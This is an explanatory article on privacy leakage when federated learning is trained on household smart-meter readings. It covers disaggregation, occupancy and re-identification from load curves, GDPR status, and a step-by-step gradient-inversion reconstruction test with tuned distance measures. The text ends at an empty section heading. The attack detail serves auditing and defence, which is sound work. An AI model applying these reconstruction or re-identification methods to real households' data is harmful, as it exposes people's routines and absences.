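# Privacy risks of federated learning on smart-meter and other time-series data

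## What federated learning on meter readings sends out, and who sees it

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that many devices or organisations hold, without gathering that data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, called an update. A server combines the updates and sends out an improved model. The method first became popular for predictive phone keyboards, which developers wanted to train on millions of people's typing without uploading their messages.

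A smart meter records a customer's electricity consumption at fixed intervals, which range from one minute to one hour according to *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025). This record, called the load curve, is the best data for forecasting the customer's demand, but it also reveals when people are at home. Federated learning could let an electricity company forecast demand while the load curve stays in the meter. Whether this protects customers depends on what the model updates contain and who can see them.

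### One training round, with meters as clients

Suppose a group of households has meters that record every 30 minutes, and a neural network forecasts the next day's readings from the previous day's. A day has 48 readings, so each training example, or window, consists of 96 consecutive readings. The first 48 go into the model (the observation part), and the next 48 are what it should forecast (the target part). A year has 17,520 readings. If the software slides the window forward half an hour at a time, one household yields 17,425 overlapping windows, and nearly every reading appears in 96 of them. If the windows don't overlap, the same year yields 182.

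A joint report by the data protection authorities of Spain and of the EU institutions (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) breaks the training procedure into six steps. For meters, the procedure goes roughly as follows. The server sends every participating meter the model's current weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. The meter, or a small computer next to it, takes a batch of its own windows, say 32, runs the 48 past readings of each through the model and compares the forecast with the 48 readings that followed. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference.

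The meter then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the error would rise if each weight in the model went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by a number called the learning rate. For a batch, the meter averages the gradients of the 32 windows into one list. It sends that list, or something built from several such lists, to the server. The server averages what it has received from all the meters, adjusts the shared weights and sends them out again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the forecasts are good enough.

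An update can contain more numbers than the data it was computed from. Even a single-layer forecaster that maps 48 inputs to 48 outputs has 48 × 48 weights plus 48 offsets, or 2,352 numbers, and its gradient has just as many. If the batch holds one window, the meter sends 2,352 numbers computed from 96 readings. Neural networks for load forecasting are usually much larger. This does not prove that anyone can reconstruct the readings, but the size of the update does not protect them.

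### One gradient, or the result of many steps

Federated learning has two standard versions, and leakage depends a good deal on which one a scheme uses. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), a client computes a gradient on a batch and sends it. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many training steps on its own, then sends its new weights or the difference between the old and new weights.

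The formulas in Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Smart Grid*, make the relation between the two plain. A client starts from the server's weights and takes κ steps. At each step it subtracts the learning rate α times the gradient of a fresh batch. What it reports at the end is

update = starting weights − final weights = α × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_κ)

where g₁ to g_κ are the gradients of the successive batches. So sending weights instead of gradients hides nothing by itself, because the server chose the starting weights and can subtract. If the client takes only one step, the server divides by the learning rate and has the gradient exactly. With more steps the server gets a sum, and it knows only the first of the weight settings at which the client computed the terms of that sum. The others never left the meter.

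If a meter trains on 320 windows in batches of 32 and makes five passes over them per round, its update sums 50 gradients, and each window contributes to five of them. Under FedSGD, the same meter would send one gradient computed from 32 windows. That single gradient is a much easier starting point for an attacker, but only tests can show how much easier.

The names FedAvg and FedSGD are not a reliable guide to what a scheme does. *Secure Federated Learning for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Delgado Fernandez, Potenciano Menci and colleagues, 2021) describes FedAvg as training without batches and communicating once per pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues' formulation uses batches and allows any value of κ. A scheme labelled FedAvg that takes one local step on a small batch is, for privacy purposes, FedSGD. Anyone judging a scheme should therefore go by the number of local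 steps, the batch size and the number of windows per round rather than the label.

In their review of the load forecasting literature, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues found two studies using FedSGD and many more using FedAvg, which needs fewer messages and, in one comparison they cite, gives more accurate forecasts. The server usually picks a random subset of clients each round, but training runs for many rounds. A household that takes part repeatedly sends many updates computed from the same readings, which gives an attacker more than one try.

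### Who wants this, and why

Electricity suppliers buy power in advance, based on how much they expect their customers to use. When the forecast is wrong, they pay imbalance costs, which end up in household bills. For a long time, suppliers got by with aggregate figures and reference profiles, which are standard curves for a typical customer. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues argue that these fit less and less well as heating and cars go electric and remote work changes daily routines. Suppliers could also use forecasts for individual homes to design tariffs. CPS-VO's *Federated Learning for Predicting Electricity Consumption with Mixed Global/Local Models* presents a US project that would train models on 15-minute meter data to forecast consumption a day ahead. The project's rationale is that better forecasts make electricity cheaper and cleaner to produce.

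Companies that run local grids need neighbourhood-level forecasts because a citywide forecast can't show whether one neighbourhood's transformer will overload. *Attacking Federated Time Series Forecasting Models* (Meijer, 2024), a Delft master's thesis carried out with the Dutch research organisation TNO, is based on this use case. TNO researchers feed load forecasts into a grid simulator to predict such overloads. Federated learning appealed to them because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of individual households' consumption data.

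AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, wants the clients to be network companies rather than meters. Smaller companies have too little data to build good scenarios, and regulation and confidentiality keep them from sharing it, according to AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning*. Filip Kjellgren, who works on energy at AI Sweden, says in its *Six AI initiatives for a smarter and more resilient power grid* (2025) that the country has about 170 local grid operators, each in its own market without competition.

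AEPD and EDPS use the term cross-device for schemes with many personal devices that each hold little data, and cross-silo for schemes with a few organisations that each hold a lot. The type of scheme affects who is protected from whom. A network company in a cross-silo scheme already holds its customers' load curves, so federated learning keeps those curves from the other companies and whoever runs the server, but not from the company itself. However, each cross-silo update mixes data from many households, whereas an update from a single meter concerns one home.

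Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for charging stations, batteries and industrial machines. *Federated Learning for Decentralized Electricity Market Optimization* (2025), a review by researchers in Szczecin, describes smart homes and charging stations sending their updates to a regional aggregator, which passes a combined version upwards. The review also covers predictive maintenance, which aims to spot failing machines from their sensor data. A manufacturer in such a scheme has commercial secrets to protect, such as when a production line runs and how hard.

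### Has anyone deployed it?

Federated learning is used on phones, but apparently not on household meters, or at least not beyond research. The Szczecin review, from September 2025, calls the existing proof-of-concept studies "limited in scope", and the publicly documented projects fit that description.

One of the two Swedish projects ran until October 2025. According to the funder's record, Vinnova's *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning* (2024), it was meant to investigate how to apply the method to grid data and what that would require, and it was hoped to produce a first model. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, contributed 328,240 kronor (less than €30,000), the budget of a feasibility study. Svenska kraftnät, the national transmission operator, funded the other project, which AI Sweden's *Federated machine learning for creating power load profiles*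 dates from April 2025 to March 2026. It aimed to produce a prototype that generates synthetic load profiles and a mock-up of a map of free grid capacity. In Austria, the funding agency FFG lists FLEDGED, a project to develop and test federated learning on data from solar inverters, heat pumps and customers in the low-voltage grid.

Two papers come closer to operation. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025), from a US national laboratory, covers voltage control and participation in retail electricity markets, but it appears to rest on co-simulation, in which linked simulators stand in for at least part of the grid. In *Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building*, Karisan, Rittipuakdee and colleagues (2026) deployed a system in a Thai university building and report that peak load fell by 6.3% on average.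 However, a university managing its own building is very different from a utility training on data from the homes of people who may not trust it.

No supplier or grid operator seems to be routinely training on household meters, so what researchers know about leakage comes from experiments with recorded data and simulated clients. The people designing these schemes can therefore still choose the settings that determine how much leaks.

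### Who could look

Most of the research focuses on the server, but someone could also learn about a household from other parts of the system.

| Observer | What they receive | Whose readings shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the server | Each selected client's update, in every round, plus the weights that went out | One household per update |
| Operator of a regional aggregator | The same, for the clients in its region | One household per update |
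| Another client | The new shared weights, plus its own update | All clients of the round, averaged |
| Eavesdropper on the connection | Weights going down and the update going up, if the link lacks encryption | One household |
| Intruder on the meter | The raw readings and the local model | One household |
| User of the finished model | The final weights, or only the forecasts | Every household that ever took part |

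The server operator is best placed to see individual updates, which arrive in readable form unless the designers add some way of hiding them. Researchers in Szczecin note that this design requires a high level of trust from all participants, and that a municipal grid company may not want to share even gradients with the national operator. Some schemes remove the server and let clients exchange parameters directly, but each household's neighbours in the network then receive what the server would have received.

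Another client sees less, but how much less depends on the size of the group. If the server weights everyone equally, a client that takes part in two successive rounds can work out the average update from the change in the shared weights. It can then multiply that average by the number of clients and subtract its own update to get the sum of everyone else's. That sum combines 99 households' updates if there are 100 clients, but it is exactly the other household's update if there are only two. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers may also collude, and clients who pool their own updates can subtract them all, leaving fewer households in the sum. Several load-forecasting studies group similar customers into clusters to improve accuracy, which also means that each model averages over fewer homes.

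Ordinary encryption of the connection protects against eavesdroppers, but the meter itself is harder to secure. AEPD and EDPS warn that device owners in a cross-device scheme generally lack the expertise and resources that an organisation can put into security. An intruder on the meter does not need to attack the update, because the readings are on the device with or without federated learning.

The last group, users of the finished model, may be the largest. Some will have the weights, for instance because every meter needs a copy to make forecasts, while others can only request forecasts. The finished model averages over many households and rounds, so it reveals less about any one household than a single update does. But the model stays in use for as long as people find it useful, whereas a server operator can delete updates after each round. The two authorities conclude that there is a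 risk of someone extracting part of the personal data from the finished model, and they want a case-by-case assessment of whether the model counts as personal data.

### The honest-but-curious server and its three questions

Most work on these attacks assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol by sending out the real model and averaging the updates correctly, but also analyses those updates to learn about the clients. The assumption doesn't specify a motive, so it fits a supplier that wants to know its customers better, an employee with access to the logs, a cloud company that hosts the server, or a burglar who has copied the stored updates. It is also realistic for an attacker to be this cautious, because clients might notice signs that the server has tampered with the model, whereas keeping a copy of each update leaves no trace.

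The server's operator normally sets the model's architecture, learning rate and batch size, and knows the weights exactly. Zhang and colleagues also include auxiliary datasets in this prior knowledge. A utility could easily find such data, because load curves from other customers show what a plausible day looks like.

The most direct attack such an observer can attempt is gradient inversion, which tries to recover the meter readings from an update. For forecasting on the local grid, Meijer considers the exact reconstruction of load data the most important thing to test. AEPD and EDPS consider reconstruction complicated and expect it to work only for a fraction of the training data. However, they are judging federated learning in general, and they also say that nobody should assume the exchanged data is anonymous. They want the organisation responsible to settle this for its own system at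 the outset.

An attacker may instead use membership inference to try to find out whether a particular household was among the clients. A user of the finished model can try this too. If the model was trained only on customers who are behind on their bills, for example, learning that a household was included reveals that it was behind on its bills.

An attacker who has the readings can usually also work out what happened in the home, such as whether the family was away last week or whether someone is up at four every morning. The attacker may not need all the readings. A reconstruction that gets every value somewhat wrong can still show a week with no evening peak.

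## Decide what must stay private: what a load curve reveals

A meter records one number per interval, and the length of the interval largely determines what someone can learn from the load curve. With a reading every few seconds, an observer can follow single appliances. With a reading every 15 or 30 minutes, which is typical for federated forecasting, most small appliances are hard to tell apart, but the household's routine is still visible.

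### How a total load comes apart into appliances

Load disaggregation starts from a simple sum. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DP2-NILM*, write a home's total load L at time t as

L(t) = l₁(t) + l₂(t) + … + l_I(t) + γ(t)

where each l is the consumption of one appliance and γ is the rest, such as devices nobody has modelled. The meter supplies only L. The task is to recover the terms on the right, or at least to tell which appliances are on.

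The engineer George Hart, who described the method in 1992, looked for characteristic power levels. The table covers an invented half hour in a kitchen, metered once a minute, and lists only the minutes in which the load changes.

| Time | Total load | Step | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 200 W | | Router and devices on standby |
| 19:04 | 2,200 W | +2,000 W | Something starts |
| 19:07 | 200 W | −2,000 W | It stops after 3 minutes: a kettle |
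| 19:10 | 290 W | +90 W | Fridge compressor starts |
| 19:12 | 2,290 W | +2,000 W | Something starts |
| 19:27 | 290 W | −2,000 W | It stops after 15 minutes: a dishwasher heating water |
| 19:30 | 200 W | −90 W | Fridge compressor stops |

The analyst first subtracts each reading from the next to find the steps, then pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size. This gives the power and running time of each device. The kettle and the dishwasher both draw 2,000 W, so only their running times distinguish them. Finally, the analyst checks the sum of the devices against the total and finds 200 W left over, which is drawn all the time.

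In real homes, appliances run at the same time and change power while they run, so newer methods train neural networks on data from homes where researchers have put a separate meter on each appliance. According to *Few Labels are all you need* (2025), collecting such data from a few dozen homes costs several hundred thousand euros. An attacker may not need such data, though. *DeviceScope* (2025) presents a method that learns to locate an appliance's use in the total load, using only that load and whether each household owns the appliance, which a supplier can find out from a customer survey.

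Disaggregation still works fairly well at one reading per minute. Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, ran six disaggregation programs on UK-DALE, a public set of British household measurements. On the main test day, with four appliances in use, the average F1 score for detecting when appliances were running was 0.773. The F1 score accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

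A 30-minute meter would have recorded the table above as a single number, 0.73 kWh, or 1,460 W on average. A heater drawing 1,260 W throughout, on top of the 200 W of standby, would give the same number. A 15-minute meter would have recorded 1,030 W and then 1,890 W, which suggests that a large load started late but doesn't identify it.

### Which appliances a half-hourly meter still shows

Half-hourly data can give some reliable information about appliances, although *BMI* (2020), a study of fuel poverty, says it gives none. Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, tested 11 classifiers on 13 appliance types in five data sets. They tested whether the classifiers could detect that a household owned an appliance in the French and Irish data, and that an appliance had run on a given day in the British data, which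 has a meter on each appliance. Their score averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" cases, so a coin flip scores about 0.5 or less.

| Appliance | Best score at 30 minutes | What the classifier saw |
|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 0.841 | One year per curve, France |
| Dishwasher | 0.835 | Six months per curve, France |
| Electric heating | 0.800 | One year per curve, France |
| Tumble dryer | 0.769 | Six months per curve, France |
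| Microwave | 0.745 | One day at a time, UK |
| Electric car | 0.730 | One year per curve, France |
| Cooker | 0.710 | 18 months per curve, Ireland |
| Kettle | 0.583 | One day at a time, UK |

These figures overstate how well the classifiers usually do, because each is the best result on the most favourable data set. The score for water heaters was only 0.637 in Ireland, where many homes have heaters that run briefly on demand. Still, it makes sense that an appliance that draws a lot of power for a long time can be detected, while a kettle mostly doesn't show up. Going from 30-minute to 1-minute readings raised the best classifier's score by 0.15 on average.

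Many of the results in the table are also based on months of data per home. An attacker who reconstructs a few one-day windows has far less data to work with, although the microwave result shows that a single day can be informative.

Detecting electric car charging in a load curve takes little machine learning. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, looked for blocks of power use of 5 kW or more, and for very even overnight blocks between 1.2 and 5 kW. They found substantial car charging at 283 of 2,968 Irish meters, though nobody could check this against actual ownership.

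For other appliances, what the attacker already knows matters more than the readings. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues compared their system's estimated shares of consumption with those from the supplier's app in the one home on which they calibrated the system. The estimates were off by 18.08 percentage points on average with meter data alone, 3.34 with a short questionnaire alone and 3.17 with both. Suppliers routinely collect such answers, so they are well placed to interpret a reconstructed curve. They would mainly learn from it when and how much people use things.

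### Routines, absences and whose curve it is

*Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye, 2024) lists what other researchers have inferred from meter readings under certain conditions: when people get up and go to bed, how many people live in a home, whether they are unemployed, and which television channel is on. Identifying the channel requires readings every few seconds, but bedtimes and working hours can be inferred from less frequent readings because they show up as rises and falls that last for hours.

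A load curve shows activity rather than presence. In *GREEND* (2014), a study of Italian and Austrian homes, an occupancy algorithm working in 15-minute slots found no activity between midnight and 6:30, when the residents were presumably asleep. A load curve can therefore reveal when a family sleeps. However, data with reliable occupancy labels is scarce. *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data* (2023) uses hourly averages from five Swiss households, covering 449 days.

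Longer absences are easier to spot. Brilland, Matheron and colleagues (2023), in *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption*, looked for absences of at least three days in two years of half-hourly data from 140 French homes. Their program cuts the curve wherever its level or variability changes, then flags a segment as an absence if its variance is far below that of the whole curve. It scored an F1 of 0.904, against 0.146 for random guessing. But the researchers had labelled the absences by looking at the same curves, and they set aside 24 homes as too hard to label. The score measures agreement with a careful human reader, and nobody checked whether the family was really away.

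Comparing average consumption instead of variance scored 0.771. Anyone with daily totals can compute the average over several days, so even a meter that reports once a day probably reveals many holidays.

An attacker may also need to find out whose curve it is. The server knows which household a meter's update came from, but a window reconstructed from a network company's update has no name attached. In *Unique in the Smart Grid*, Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022) found that five consecutive half-hourly readings singled out more than 90% of about 2.5 million French homes, and three daily totals did the same among 25 million. Someone who knows those readings from another source can pick out the matching curve.

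These matches require readings exact to the watt or watt-hour, which a reconstruction may not reproduce. Rounding to the nearest 100 W, a rough stand-in for reconstruction error, still left 40% of homes unique after seven half-hourly readings. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt left about 0.5% unique, or 12,500 homes.

Cretu and colleagues matched households without needing exact matches between readings. They trained a neural network to turn a week of hourly readings into 32 numbers, so that two weeks from the same home give similar numbers. Given one week from a British home, the system picked out that home's record from another week 54.5% of the time among 5,139 homes, compared with 0.02% for random guessing. Among 67,309 homes, it succeeded 29.2% of the time. Removing names and customer numbers from load curves therefore gives little protection against anyone who holds another week of the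 same household's data.

### Scaling hides the kilowatts and leaves the shape

Neural networks train better on small numbers, so developers usually scale the readings to between 0 and 1 first:

scaled reading = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Gradient inversion recovers these scaled values. A scaled value of 0.2 means 1.25 kW if a household's readings range from 0.05 to 6.05 kW, but 0.65 kW if they range from 0.05 to 3.05 kW. Without the minimum and maximum, the attacker knows the shape of the day's load curve but not its values in kilowatts.

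The shape of a load curve is enough for most inferences about routine, because it shows when consumption rises in the morning, when it peaks and whether weekdays differ from weekends. Scaling the curve doesn't affect Brilland and colleagues' test for absences, because it multiplies the variances of the segment and the whole curve by the same factor. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues also cite work by Beckel and others that used Irish data to classify household characteristics from load shapes alone.

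The attacker loses any inference that depends on a threshold in kilowatts, such as the 5 kW rule for car chargers, but a long, flat block every night still suggests a car or a water heater. Scaling each window separately would hide more, because a quiet holiday would then fill the same range as a busy Monday. Cretu and colleagues also scaled their data to between 0 and 1, but their result may reflect consumption level as well as shape, because a large consumer still looks large if all homes share one scale.

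The scale itself may not be hard to recover. If every client uses the same minimum and maximum, the server's operator normally knows both. If each meter uses its own and keeps them private, a supplier may still be able to work them out from the bills. The total for a billing period depends only on the scaled readings, the minimum and the maximum, so two fully reconstructed periods give two equations with two unknowns. With fewer reconstructed windows, the supplier could still estimate the scale from average consumption. Keeping the scale on the meter adds almost no overhead and is worth doing, but designers shouldn't rely on it to hide routines or absences.

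### Changing the curve before the meter records it

A home battery can disguise the load before it reaches the meter, because charging makes the meter record more than the household is using and discharging makes it record less. Zhang and Mustafa's controller uses this to imitate appliances. It stores ten recorded runs of appliances such as kettles, toasters and dishwashers, and chooses when to replay one by charging or discharging the battery. It learned by trial and error and was rewarded whenever a neural network trained on ordinary load curves did worse at reproducing the true load curve. It never had access to the six disaggregation programs used to test it.

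On UK-DALE, the disguise raised the programs' average error in estimating appliance power by 107% and cut their F1 scores by 79%. On the main UK-DALE test day, the average F1 fell from 0.773 to 0.161. On REDD, a similar data set from the United States, the error rose by 166% and F1 fell by 80%.

The results varied a good deal between days and homes. On a winter Friday, F1 fell only from 0.687 to 0.361, and in another house from 0.837 to 0.568, so an attacker could still infer quite a lot. Halving the battery's capacity from the 8 kWh assumed in the main results to 4 kWh cut the F1 reduction from 79% to 42%. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the controller more than paid for itself in the simulation by charging when power was cheap, though Zhang and Mustafa assumed a battery without charging losses.

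A bigger uncertainty is that all six programs were trained on undisguised curves. An attacker who knows about the battery could train on disguised ones, which Zhang and Mustafa leave to future work. They also used 1-minute readings and measured appliance detection, so their figures don't show how well the method hides an empty house in half-hourly data. An 8 kWh battery can't hide a car that charges at 7 kW for four hours.

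Disguising the load suits federated learning because the protection is applied before training. The training windows, the update and the finished model all derive from the disguised curve, so even a perfect reconstruction reveals only that curve. The supplier has to buy the power that the meter records, so the disguised load is also the one it needs to forecast. However, randomly timed fake kettle use presumably makes the load harder to forecast.

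### What leaked readings can cost a household

Meter data does leak. *A Unified Privacy-Preserving Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Xiao, Alduaij and Weng) cites a 2025 breach at the Canadian utility Nova Scotia Power and lawsuits by residents against utilities that shared raw usage data without authorisation. The harm from someone knowing your bedtime is hard to price, but one simulation estimates the financial cost of a trading partner knowing your load.

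*Privacy-preserving Local Electricity Market* (He and Zhang) simulates ten households, seven with solar panels, that trade power through an agent. The agent sets a price for each household, runs a shared battery and acts as the federated learning server, combining updates to a forecasting model. Its prices must lie between what the utility pays for surplus solar power and what the utility charges for electricity, so no household can do worse than by dealing with the utility directly.

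When the agent received only model updates, the seven solar households saved between 2.13% and 17.04% compared with the utility's prices. When it had all their data, they saved 0.12% or less, because the agent could forecast each household's load and response to prices and so offer terms barely better than the utility's. He and Zhang call this a cost increase of 2% to 17%, but it is more exactly the loss of a discount. The three homes without panels could lose little because they had saved under 2% to begin with.

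With only the previous day's readings, the agent took between about half and nine-tenths of the savings of four solar households, and almost nothing from the other three. This matters because a typical forecasting window is one day long. He and Zhang gave the agent the readings directly instead of reconstructing them from updates, so their result shows what a successful attack would be worth in one small simulated market, but does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

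### Readings, models and updates under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A household's load curve qualifies, and Voyez and colleagues, some of whom work for the French grid operator Enedis, treat this as obvious. The curve remains personal data after the customer's name is deleted if someone can reasonably restore the link. Cretu and colleagues note that, under guidance from the EU's former advisory group of data protection authorities, linking two records of the same person could be enough to mean the data was never anonymous. A company's load curve is generally not personal data, so a factory has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law.

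Federated training still falls under the regulation. A program that computes gradients from the readings processes personal data, even if it runs inside the customer's own meter, and whoever decides why and how the data is processed needs a legal basis for it.

Whether the finished model is personal data depends on what someone could extract from it. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to document this, including evidence of resistance to membership inference and reconstruction attacks.

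The opinion is about models, but the same reasoning applies to updates, and the case for treating them as personal data is stronger. A meter's update concerns one known customer, so the only open question is whether someone could extract the readings with reasonable effort. It is safer to treat such an update as personal data unless tests on that system show otherwise. Whether a network company's update is personal data depends more on the batch size and the number of training steps.

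The definition of personal data is in dispute. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that whether data with names replaced by codes is personal data for a given recipient depends on whether that recipient could identify the people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in its "Digital Omnibus" package, and in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt it. Anyone who wants to rely on the narrower definition should first check whether it has become law.

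It would make little difference to a supplier that runs its own server, because the supplier knows who its customers are. It could matter to an outside cloud company that receives updates labelled only with random numbers and has no customer list. Even then, the supplier that arranged the training would still be responsible for it under the regulation.

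## Run a reconstruction test

In a reconstruction test, the people who build or audit a federated scheme attack it themselves. They compute an update from windows of readings they already have, give an attack program only what a real attacker would have, and compare the program's output with the true readings. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that such attacks can recover small images and short texts almost exactly from gradients. A successful reconstruction proves that the scheme leaks, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better attack might have succeeded.

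### The procedure

1. Fix what the attacker knows. An honest-but-curious server has the current model and all the training settings, including the loss function and the lengths of the observation and target parts. Decide also whether the attacker has auxiliary data, meaning load curves from other customers or other periods.
2. Capture an update. Take a batch of real windows, scale them as the meters would, and compute the update with the code the meters will run. Keep the weights it started from.
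3. Fill a batch of the same shape with random numbers. These dummy windows need both an observation part and a target part.
4. Run the dummy windows through the model and compute their gradient.
5. Measure the distance between this gradient and the captured one, and adjust the dummy readings slightly so that the distance shrinks. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a few thousand times. Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, used 5,000 repetitions on load data.
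6. Score the final dummy windows against the true ones.

Step 5 keeps the weights fixed and changes the guessed readings until their gradient matches the shared one, whereas ordinary training changes the weights until the forecasts fit the readings. This means differentiating a gradient, which works best if the model is smooth. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU, a common function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, with a smooth alternative. A tester shouldn't do this, because the result would apply to a different model. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, changed the search method instead and reconstructed images from deep networks with ReLU.

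Batches make the search harder because the gradient is an average over the windows, so every order of the windows fits it equally well. Four windows have 24 possible orders, and 32 windows have more than 10³⁵. Zhu and colleagues found that the search got stuck when it adjusted the whole batch at once, and that adjusting one dummy example at a time solved this for small batches. Before scoring, the tester has to pair each reconstructed window with the true window it matches best.

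If the scheme uses FedAvg, the captured update is a sum of many gradients. According to Meijer, several attacks divide the weight change by the learning rate and the number of steps, then treat the result as the gradient of one large batch. This approximation works if the learning rate is below about 0.01. The tester can also simulate every local step on the dummy windows, which is more accurate but takes far more computing time.

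The assumptions in step 1 can decide the result. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks made strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also describes a gap between attacks under controlled conditions and the risk in realistic deployments. TS-Inverse also makes an assumption that favors the attacker. Meijer and colleagues took the auxiliary data from the validation part of each data set and attacked one customer per set, so the auxiliary readings apparently came from the victim's own history. A supplier with old meter data might have such readings, but an outside cloud company wouldn't. It makes sense to run the test twice, once with the victim's older readings and once with only other customers'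 data.

Attackers can also combine several updates from the same household. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several rounds as a recent extension of these attacks, along with larger batches and generative models that supply realistic-looking data. Since meters would take part in many rounds, a test on a single update may understate the risk.

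### Which distance to use

The attacks differ most in how they measure the distance between the dummy gradient g′ and the captured gradient g:

squared distance = Σ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ)²

cosine distance = 1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ × ‖g‖)

absolute distance = Σ |g′ᵢ − gᵢ|

Zhu and colleagues used the squared distance. Geiping and colleagues switched to the cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their size. They argued that the size mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while the direction carries information about the example. They treated the labels as known because, in image classification, the attacker can usually calculate them separately.

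In forecasting, the label is the target part, a series of private readings that the attacker also has to recover. The size of the gradient matters here because cosine distance compares only direction. If the model trains on squared error and the observation part stays the same, the gradient from one window is proportional to the forecast errors. Suppose the model forecasts 0.30 for two half hours and the true readings are 0.40 and 0.25. Targets of 0.50 and 0.20 would double both errors, which would double the gradient without changing its direction. The cosine distance would then be zero for both the right and the wrong targets.

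This fits what Meijer saw. Attacks with the cosine distance produced noisy targets, and some had the right shape but sat slightly too low.

The squared distance does take size into account, but a few large entries can dominate it. If one entry is off by 0.1 and another by 0.001, the first counts 10,000 times as much in the squared distance but only 100 times as much in the absolute distance. Meijer and colleagues chose the absolute distance for this reason. They compared the distances on a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a forecaster that applies filters along the series, using 15-minute electricity data and a batch of four windows. The sMAPE error on the targets, which ranges from 0 (exact) to 2 (worst), was 0.13 with the absolute distance, 0.81 with the squared distance and 0.82 with the cosine distance. On simpler networks, they found that no distance was consistently best.

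*TIP* (2026), a paper about a defence, still gives only the squared and cosine distances when it describes the general attack. Auditors who rely on a standard image attack may therefore miss leakage that they would find using the absolute distance.

### Why smoothness penalties hurt load data

Many different windows can produce similar gradients, so attacks often add a penalty that steers the search towards realistic data. Geiping and colleagues used total variation, which for a series is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

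total variation = Σ |Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ|

The penalty makes sense for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. But a household's load jumps when someone turns on the oven, and the penalty flattens these jumps.

Meijer and colleagues measured the effect with single windows and a small convolutional network. A light penalty on the observation part raised its error from 0.002 to 0.029 on the public Electricity 370 data (15-minute readings from 370 customers) and from 0.016 to 0.170 on a private data set of 37 households. A stronger penalty on the target part cut the error on the Electricity 370 targets from 0.094 to 0.009, but raised the error on the observations to 0.797. These tests used the cosine distance, which already reconstructs targets poorly, so they don't show that a better attack would benefit from smoothing the targets.

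### Attacks that learn to read gradients

*Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search with a neural network that takes in a gradient and outputs the data. The attacker draws batches from the auxiliary data, computes their gradients with the current model weights, and trains the network to reproduce each batch from its gradient. The training error uses whichever ordering of the batch fits best, so the network doesn't have to guess the order. If the gradient is too long, the attacker randomly assigns its entries to a smaller number of bins and adds up each bin.

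This approach is most useful against protected updates. A scheme may add noise to the gradient, send only the sign of each entry, or delete all but the largest entries. A search that tries to match the unprotected gradient of dummy data to the protected gradient then has the wrong objective, unless someone redesigns the distance measure for that protection. The learning attacker applies the same protection to the training gradients, so the network learns to reconstruct data from protected gradients.

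Wu and colleagues tested this on a small network, computing each gradient from a single small photograph. The figures are mean squared errors, so a lower number means a closer reconstruction.

| Protection | Geiping and colleagues' attack | Search with an image generator | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
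| Added noise | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

Someone who tested only with the two searches would have concluded that noise and sign compression work well. Meijer and colleagues found the same for these two protections on load data. But the search with an image generator was the best attack when there was no protection, so an audit should include both types of attack.

The auxiliary dataset can be small. With protection in place, 500 photographs were enough to beat both searches, and 5,000 worked almost as well as 50,000. One home's meter already supplies thousands of overlapping windows a year, though these vary much less than the same number of photographs would. The type of data matters more than the amount. The error was very high when the auxiliary photographs contained none of the victim's categories, but it fell sharply when 1% of them came from those categories. Wu and colleagues also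 improved the results without matching photographs by generating artificial ones with similar frequency patterns.

This approach has some drawbacks. Wu and colleagues tested photographs in batches of at most four, and Meijer found that the learned reconstructions of load curves often lacked fine detail. The network also learns from gradients at one set of weights, so a tester who attacks several rounds probably has to retrain it for each one. Training took about an hour and a half on one graphics card in the photograph tests.

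### TS-Inverse step by step

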